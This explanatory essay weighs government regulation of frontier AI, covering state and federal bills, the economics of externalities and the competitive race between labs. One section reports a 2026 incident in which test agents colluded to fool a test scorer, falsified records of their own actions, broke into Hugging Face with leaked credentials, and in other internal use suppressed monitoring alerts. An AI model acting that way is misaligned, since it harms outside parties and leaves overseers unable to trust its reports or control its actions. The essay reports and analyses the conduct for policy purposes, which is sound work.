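# Whether governments should regulate frontier AI, and why the argument often turns to company motives instead

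## What regulating frontier AI means, and three questions that are often confused

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these are the newest systems from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single model can write software, tutor a child or help plan a cyberattack, so government rules for single-purpose products fit it badly. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have argued since 2023 over whether these models need rules of their own. Some of the companies that build them have asked for such rules. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank. These requests have drawn attention to the companies' motives, and often away from the rules themselves.

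A statute needs a sharper boundary than "most capable". American bills usually set it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The common threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which CSIS traces to a 2023 executive order by President Biden.

### The kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

The mildest kind of regulation is a transparency law, which makes developers publish their safety procedures and report incidents but gives the government no power to stop a release. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is the standard example. Under it, a company writes a safety framework explaining how it looks for catastrophic risks in its models and what it does about them, and publishes a version of it. The company largely decides how cautious its framework will be. In the state laws, "catastrophic" means roughly 50 or more deaths, or over $1 billion in damage.

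Incident reporting rules are usually part of a transparency law, but they have a separate purpose, which is to tell officials about events a company might prefer to keep to itself. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. California and Illinois give them 15 days, or 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House of Representatives, covers four kinds, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four require no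 harm, so officials would hear about near misses.

In an outside audit, someone other than the company checks its claims. Illinois was the first to require one. Its SB 315 obliges large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But a developer with a thin safety plan can pass a compliance audit by following that plan faithfully. To close this gap for the biggest companies, the FRONTIER Act would have licensed verifiers judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

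Pre-release testing examines the model rather than the company's procedures. Before customers have the model, testers check whether it can, for instance, help an amateur make a biological weapon. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding example. It requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, but they may do so themselves. The American version is voluntary. In his order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies for up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, and the final text expressly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

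Testing alone leaves the developer to decide whether to release a model, while a power to block gives that decision to the state, at least in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. By comparison, the maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

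Limits on the pace of development are the strongest measure, because they would apply to a company even if its latest model had done well in testing. The mildest such limit, called pacing, would slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further, by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. His proposal is still only a call to colleagues, and no American law limits the pace of frontier development.

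### Regulating the model, its uses or the company

Lawmakers also have to choose what a rule applies to. A model-based rule covers any model that crosses a technical line, such as an amount of training compute, whoever built it and whatever it is for. Such a rule can apply before anyone has used the model, but compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised this objection when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model with a reported cost of only $6 million, although CSIS notes that the full cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. The number of models covered also depends on where the line is set. As of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three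 models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The European Union sets its line for the heaviest duties at 10²⁵, and its AI Office can also designate models below it.

A use-based rule governs what people do with a model, such as how a lender scores applicants with it or whether a chatbot may pose as a therapist. Harm often happens when a model is used, and one model has thousands of uses, most of them harmless. But some of the dangers that worry safety researchers don't involve customers. A thief can copy a model's weights before release, and a developer can lose control of a system it runs only in its own offices. A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, treated rules on development separately from rules on use. It would have preempted (overridden with federal law) state laws on developing models for three years, while leaving states free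 to regulate their use and deployment, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes.

Company-based rules select developers by size. In Illinois, most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The argument for a size threshold is partly that it spares small developers the cost of compliance. California's AB 2013, which makes developers post summaries of their training data, has no threshold, so startups and open-source projects must comply too. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives this as a reason to override the law. But a revenue test alone can miss large developers, since a laboratory may spend billions on training well before it sells much. The FRONTIER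 Act therefore counts spending as well. It defines a "large" developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, and a "very large" one as having revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending.

Most actual laws mix approaches. SB 53 combines a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the company, and New York's final text adopted the same two thresholds.

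### From SB 1047 to December 2026

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model and would have put duties on operators of large computing clusters. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned with the much lighter SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, the same month President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audits begin a year later.

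In Washington, the administration finished the voluntary testing framework under its June order in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 23 July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the core of the three state laws with a national standard. Another House bill from that month would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*). Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan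 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Three House members released an outline of another bipartisan bill on 19 November.

As of early December, the United States has three state laws and no federal statute on frontier AI. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) says Democrats will probably control both chambers of Congress from January. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) adds that any bill must still survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation.

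### Is the rule good, is its proposer sincere, has its proposer behaved well?

When a company backs or fights one of these bills, people tend to ask three questions at once. The policy question is whether the rule would do more good than harm, whoever proposes it. The sincerity question is whether the company holds its position for the reasons it gives. The conduct question is whether the company has acted responsibly, kept its promises and obeyed the law. Each question needs different evidence. The policy question requires evidence about risks, costs and enforcement. To judge sincerity, outsiders can only infer what people inside the company believe and want, but they can judge conduct from the company's record.

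The three questions can have very different answers, as an invented case shows. Five dye works upstream of a town all discharge solvent into the river. The largest, Harrow Dyes, asks the state to cap every plant's discharge. Meeting the cap would cost the five firms a total of $4 million a year. The town, which has to clean its drinking water, would save $10 million. Then a reporter finds that Harrow fitted filters last year, so its four rivals would bear nearly all the cost. She also finds that, until the filters went in, Harrow's night shift used to empty tanks into the river in breach of its permit.

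Harrow's professed love of the river now looks doubtful, and its record is plainly bad. But the cap would still save the town $10 million a year for $4 million, since nothing the reporter found changes either number. An opponent who answers the proposal with "they only want to hurt their competitors" may well be right, but this is a motive attack, a reply that disputes a speaker's reasons for holding a position and not the position itself.

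Other combinations of answers are also possible. Suppose Harrow's owner has never broken a permit and campaigns to ban a red pigment that she believes is poisonous. If chemists show that the pigment is harmless, her law is a bad one, even though she is sincere and well behaved. Or suppose that Harrow's managers truly want the cap but go on discharging solvent until it passes, because if Harrow alone paid for filters, it would have to charge more than its rivals. They are sincere and the law is desirable, but their conduct is harmful. Critics will call them hypocrites, perhaps fairly, but the competitive pressure that keeps them polluting is also a reason for a rule that binds all five plants.

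The policy question has to be about a particular rule rather than regulation in general, because someone can favour incident reporting and oppose a power to block releases, or like a bill's purpose and reject its text. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft Great American AI Act the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said that it should not pass as written and asked for narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

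The other two questions matter for other decisions. A customer deciding whether to trust Harrow's promises, or a prosecutor deciding whether to charge it, needs to know about the night shift. That information is sometimes relevant to the policy question too. If the $10 million estimate came from Harrow's own laboratory, the firm's history of concealment would be a good reason to have someone else measure the river. If the proposed law let each plant report its own discharges, the emptied tanks would be evidence that the law should provide for inspectors. In either case, a critic who brings up Harrow's past can name the part of the proposal it affects, whether a figure that needs checking or a clause that relies on the plants' honesty.

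## Harm to outsiders and what companies know that others do not

The cap on Harrow and its neighbours was a good rule because the town was paying to clean up pollution that other people had caused. Economists call a cost like the town's an externality: it falls on people outside a transaction, so neither the seller nor the buyer takes it into account. The main argument for regulating frontier AI is that dangerous models impose a cost of the same kind, and perhaps a far larger one. It has five premises:

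1. Frontier AI can cause large harm to people who neither build it nor buy it.
2. A developer would bear only part of the cost of that harm.
3. Outsiders cannot judge the risk well enough to protect themselves.
4. Lawsuits and pressure from customers do not make up the difference.
5. Some rules would make up part of it at an acceptable cost.

If all five are true of a particular rule, a government has good reason to adopt it. But an opponent could agree that the models are dangerous and still reject the argument, for instance because they think courts already handle the danger well enough or that officials would choose the wrong safeguards.

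### Why a company might skip a worthwhile safeguard

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, perhaps by helping someone take down a country's payment systems. The expected loss to society is $1 billion. But the company is worth only $20 billion and can't pay out more than that, so its expected loss is $20 million. A $200 million safeguard would remove the risk. Buying it would leave society $800 million better off in expectation, but the company $180 million worse off. If the managers consider only the company's finances, they will release the model without the safeguard.

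More generally, let *p* be the chance of disaster, *H* the harm, *A* the most the company can pay and *c* the cost of a safeguard that removes the risk. Society should want the safeguard whenever *pH* is greater than *c*, but the company gains from it only when *pA* is greater than *c*. In the example, the company will skip any safeguard that costs between $20 million and $1 billion. Courts can't fix this by awarding more, since victims would still collect no more than $20 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The company's incentive is even weaker if victims might never trace the harm to it. A 50% chance of that cuts its expected loss to $10 million.

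A company's concern for its reputation doesn't remove the problem, because a ruined reputation can't cost the owners more than the company is worth. Managers may also care about strangers, or about their own families, who would face the same disaster. But competition discourages them from acting on that concern, since a company may fall behind its rivals if it is the only one to pay for a safeguard.

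The result depends on the invented figures. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $100 million, and the safeguard would cost society more than it saved. The break-even point is 1 in 5,000, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. In surveys, AI researchers' estimates vary widely. A company that could pay more than $200 billion would buy the safeguard out of self-interest, so the argument is stronger for a young laboratory than for Google's parent, Alphabet.

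### Lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand

Governments can encourage care by letting victims sue after an accident or by setting safety requirements before one. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two methods in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He found that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether it would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

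One reason to prefer rules to liability for a catastrophe caused by AI is that the company responsible might be unable to pay for the damage, as the example shows. Another is that it might escape a suit. If a model gave a terrorist one useful piece of advice among many, the victims would struggle to prove that the model's advice made the difference. However, liability costs less to run, because courts act only after someone has suffered harm, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones.

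Liability also tends to have an advantage because a developer usually understands its own model better than any official does. The threat of a lawsuit lets the developer use that understanding to choose the cheapest precaution, whereas an official who knows less may require an expensive one that does little. This is a reason to be wary of detailed technical commands, but a much weaker reason to oppose rules that make developers tell officials what they know.

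In a formal model that he published the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell concluded that using both methods is generally better than using either alone. Neither produces the right amount of care on its own, because regulators lack perfect information and companies discount the threat of a suit that they might avoid or be unable to pay for. On this view, liability can handle a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund policy, and the case for safety rules is strongest where the harm would be too big to pay for or too hard to trace.

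### The attack on Hugging Face

All of this matters only because frontier models can do harm. The best-documented evidence of that comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. (An agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

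On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. By mistake, OpenAI had given some of them impossible tasks, and it was mostly these agents that started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, many about how to fool the program that scored the test. Some agents ran experiments to collect information for the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own results.

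The attack grew out of this effort. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the following afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. Around 700 agents took part, and they seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

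The damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion themselves, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

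LawAI reports that by late August Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had also announced serious failures to contain agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his company's incidents as similar to the attack on Hugging Face but less severe, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if that attack had happened to it.

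Sceptics can fairly reply that these cases fall far short of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei himself calls the economic damage minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he doesn't show how he arrived at this forecast. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot", which implies that the attack itself was not a catastrophe.

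The setting was also unusual, because OpenAI had told the models to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves in ordinary use. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta rejects talk of "rogue" AI. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If he is right, better security and closer supervision might prevent most repeats. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls would be enough as agents become more capable.

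Which side is right about the cause makes little difference to the argument about externalities. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but still had to deal with the intrusion. If carelessness was the cause, that also fits the argument, because a company has less reason to be careful when other people bear much of the harm. So the July attack is good evidence that frontier development can harm outsiders even before a model goes on sale.

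It is much weaker evidence for the $1 trillion disaster. OpenAI could easily pay for damage on the scale of July's, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't arise, and Shavell's analysis would favor relying mainly on lawsuits. The argument that a company couldn't pay applies only to harm thousands of times larger. Whether such harm is likely depends on how quickly the models' abilities grow and on whether developers learn to control them. The incidents show that control was poor in the summer of 2026. They don't provide a probability for the formula, and they aren't evidence about biological weapons, which worry many supporters of regulation just as much.

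### What outsiders could find out

The July attack is better evidence for the premise that outsiders can't judge the risk. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows something important that another doesn't. Buyers of used cars face it, but they can at least pay a mechanic to inspect the car, or walk away. Hugging Face wasn't buying anything from OpenAI and had no way of knowing that the test was under way. OpenAI's customers didn't know about the dangerous test either, so they couldn't have punished the company for it by taking their business elsewhere.

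Outsiders still depend heavily on what the company chooses to tell them. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The incidents probably vary in seriousness, and some could be trivial, but the public can't check that without descriptions of the other 50 or so. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI also refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents.

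OpenAI gave the three outside researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their inquiry didn't cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans for preventing a repeat. A fuller investigation would need much more access. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) explains.

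A company can refuse all of this when no law requires it. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, said in August that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate serious cases. The voluntary system does have some merit. Within seven weeks of the attack, the public had OpenAI's technical report and a detailed outside account that included embarrassing findings. A company that expected a regulator to use every admission against it might have been less open.

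The July attack also showed that disclosure rules are limited, because a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The agents were also working on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read those records. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A reporting deadline does little good if nobody at the company knows there is anything to report, which strengthens the case for requiring better monitoring or outside testing rather than relying on disclosure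 alone.

### Whether existing law is enough

The privacy group EPIC wrote "No law has an AI exemption" in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, its account of a suit that Florida brought in June 2026. Laws on consumer protection, privacy and data security already apply to AI. Opponents of new statutes can argue that because courts deal with what a company has actually done, lawmakers don't have to guess in advance which dangers will turn out to be real. Several legal actions from late 2026 test this argument.

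California's case is the most closely tied to the July attack. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. According to Boone, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

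If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the illegal practices, which could be a strong remedy. The fines are harder to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation per incident, the fines for 80 incidents and two defendants would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one for every user misled, the total would be far higher. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it improperly obtained, but this would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim for its losses.

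Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked for much more when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November. They rely on the same unfair competition law and want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their evidence includes recent hacking incidents and the executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

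A victory would prevent future harm more completely than any bill now before Congress, but the plaintiffs have a difficult case. Under California's law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves, and the groups say they had to divert resources from other work. They would also have to persuade a judge that forecasts of disaster justify halting an industry. If they did, one judge applying a general statute on business practices would have imposed a limit that no legislature has voted for. That would be awkward for anyone who prefers existing law because it is less intrusive than regulation.

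The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began its inquiry in the summer. In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic told prospective investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. The agency hasn't accused either company of breaking the law. If it finds an unfair or deceptive practice, it can order the company to stop, but under its broad ban on such practices it generally can't seek fines unless the company later disobeys the order.

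None of these actions had produced a ruling against a developer by mid-November. Lawsuits of this size commonly take years to reach a judgment. A court can issue a temporary order much sooner, but it may not. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending two months later, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Amodei worried that a far more destructive swarm could arrive within 6 to 12 months. Even if it took twice that long, it could cause a disaster before the courts reach a judgment.

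Consumer protection law also fits the danger poorly, because a claim of deception depends on what a company promised. A laboratory that admitted its containment was poor would have misled nobody, but others on the internet would be in just as much danger. California's nuisance claim and the rules against unfair practices can apply to such a company, but a court would first have to decide how much containment is enough, and its order would bind only the defendants. OpenAI's spokesman made a similar complaint about Florida's suit when he asked for policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

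Still, the objection has some force. OpenAI gave the figure of 80 incidents to a state attorney general who was using ordinary investigative powers, not a new AI statute. The threat of similar suits probably makes other developers more careful. Existing law therefore covers part of the gap, particularly for harms that a company can afford to pay for, like July's. It does much less about a loss large enough to bankrupt the company before the victims reach court.

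### What a rule could add, and what it could cost

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to qualified outside testers, who would look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. This would address the judgment-proof problem directly, because a company would have to take precautions however little it could pay in damages later. Compulsory insurance is another option. It would increase the amount victims could collect, but no insurer could cover a loss of $1 trillion.

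A rule also costs money when it covers companies that pose no danger. Suppose ten companies are each about to release a model, and only one model carries the 1 in 1,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster. If a law made all ten buy the $200 million safeguard, they would spend $2 billion to prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, and society would be better off without the law. Now suppose a $10 million test can identify the dangerous model. Testing all ten would cost $100 million and the one necessary safeguard would cost $200 million, so society would gain $700 million.

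Some precautions may cost companies little money. After the July attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated testing environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, so it could evidently afford these measures. Supporters of regulation can ask why OpenAI acted only after an attack on another company, while opponents can point out that it acted without a new law. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI argue in *Radical Optionality* that a class of policies would improve safety without slowing innovation much, and that governments should start with those.

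Compliance may also become cheaper as AI takes over the paperwork. Another LawAI paper, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, suggests that a rule should take effect only once software can check compliance cheaply and accurately. In its example, the check could cost no more than $10,000 per model and could wrongly flag or clear no more than 1% of models. But automation wouldn't reduce the losses from a compulsory wait before release, or from talented engineers spending their time on less useful work. And the savings in the ten-company example depend entirely on having a test that can tell the dangerous model from the other nine.

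## Competition between companies and between countries

According to the race argument for regulation, even a company that wants to be careful may need a law that also binds its rivals, because rivals that skip a safeguard can overtake it. If every company had to take the same precautions, none would fall behind. The argument applies even if managers care deeply about strangers, because they may think that giving up the lead would only hand it to less careful people. Opponents of regulation use the same reasoning, arguing that American law can't slow companies in China, which could then overtake American ones.

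### A game with two companies

Suppose two American companies, A and B, must each choose between slowing down for safety work and racing ahead. The table shows each company's payoffs, which include its profits and its share of the danger.

| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

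Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to race or slow down, and score each outcome so that higher is better. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise.

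Suppose the government imposes a penalty worth 2 on any company that races. Racing then brings A only 2 if B slows and 0 if B races. Slowing still brings A 3 if B slows and 1 if B races, so A does better by slowing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both companies slow, neither pays the penalty, and each gets 3. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, since racing never brings a company more than 1 more than slowing does. Companies in this position have a good reason to ask for a law that restricts them.

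The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If a company racing alone were so likely to cause a disaster that racing past a slow rival was worth only 2.5, each would slow down if it expected the other to. The companies would then need a way to check on each other more than they needed a penalty.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) first made this argument formally, using a richer model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much precaution to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions make a disaster less likely but slow the team down, and the team furthest ahead wins. The model also includes enmity, meaning how much a team would mind losing to another, which ranges from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster).

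In a simple model of a race, two teams know each other's strength, and taking full precautions sets a team back by one unit of progress. The leader is ahead by *d* and takes a fraction *s* of full precautions, which is also the chance that its win would be safe. To overtake it, the rival must cut its own precautions to just under *s* − *d*, which would then be its chance of winning safely. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival, where *e* is its enmity toward the leader. The rival will therefore cut its precautions to overtake whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so a leader that wants to stay ahead can't take more precautions than that. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes precautions of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the enmity fell to 0.5, the leader could double its precautions, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

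Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about each team's capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much caution it has to give up to win.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a slowdown was already necessary. He said that AI was speeding up the research that produces the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave.

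Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might go wrong. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators check its safety practices and report incidents, giving them roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

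The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November and set out five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model each time it began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
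3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had granted voluntarily would become compulsory.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing.** A model that reached certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

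Amodei wants this law to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The fourth principle is the newest, and the race argument applies to it most directly. A company that has just trained a better model can immediately use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. If it waits, it gives up that help while its rivals keep theirs.

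Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has also postponed the main training of its next models from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

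Amodei proposes that the law require a wait four to six times as long as the one his company has adopted. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of both, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. All these figures are middle estimates from a very wide range.

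Competition is one possible explanation for the gap. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that alone waited 90 days after every major model would fall much further behind. But a company that wanted credit for caution while giving up little would also choose a short wait. Under either explanation, a law would produce a longer wait than Anthropic has chosen.

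Anthropic's steps also show that the game is too simple. In the table, no company slows without a penalty, yet Anthropic has slowed some of its work. Investors didn't immediately punish it, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, although one morning's trading is little guide to what the delay will cost. Amodei also argues that a good example can spread without a law, because talented recruits prefer responsible companies and rivals notice. Within hours, OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. But evaluators needn't slow a company much, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy an expensive delay. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini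 models.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in August that the company might slow its most advanced work and that he hoped rivals would follow. In September he welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, OpenAI had begun writing safety cases, which are explicit arguments that a training run is safe, before runs it expected to increase capability significantly.

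OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each of a series of thresholds. This requirement is close to Amodei's fifth principle. OpenAI hasn't said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

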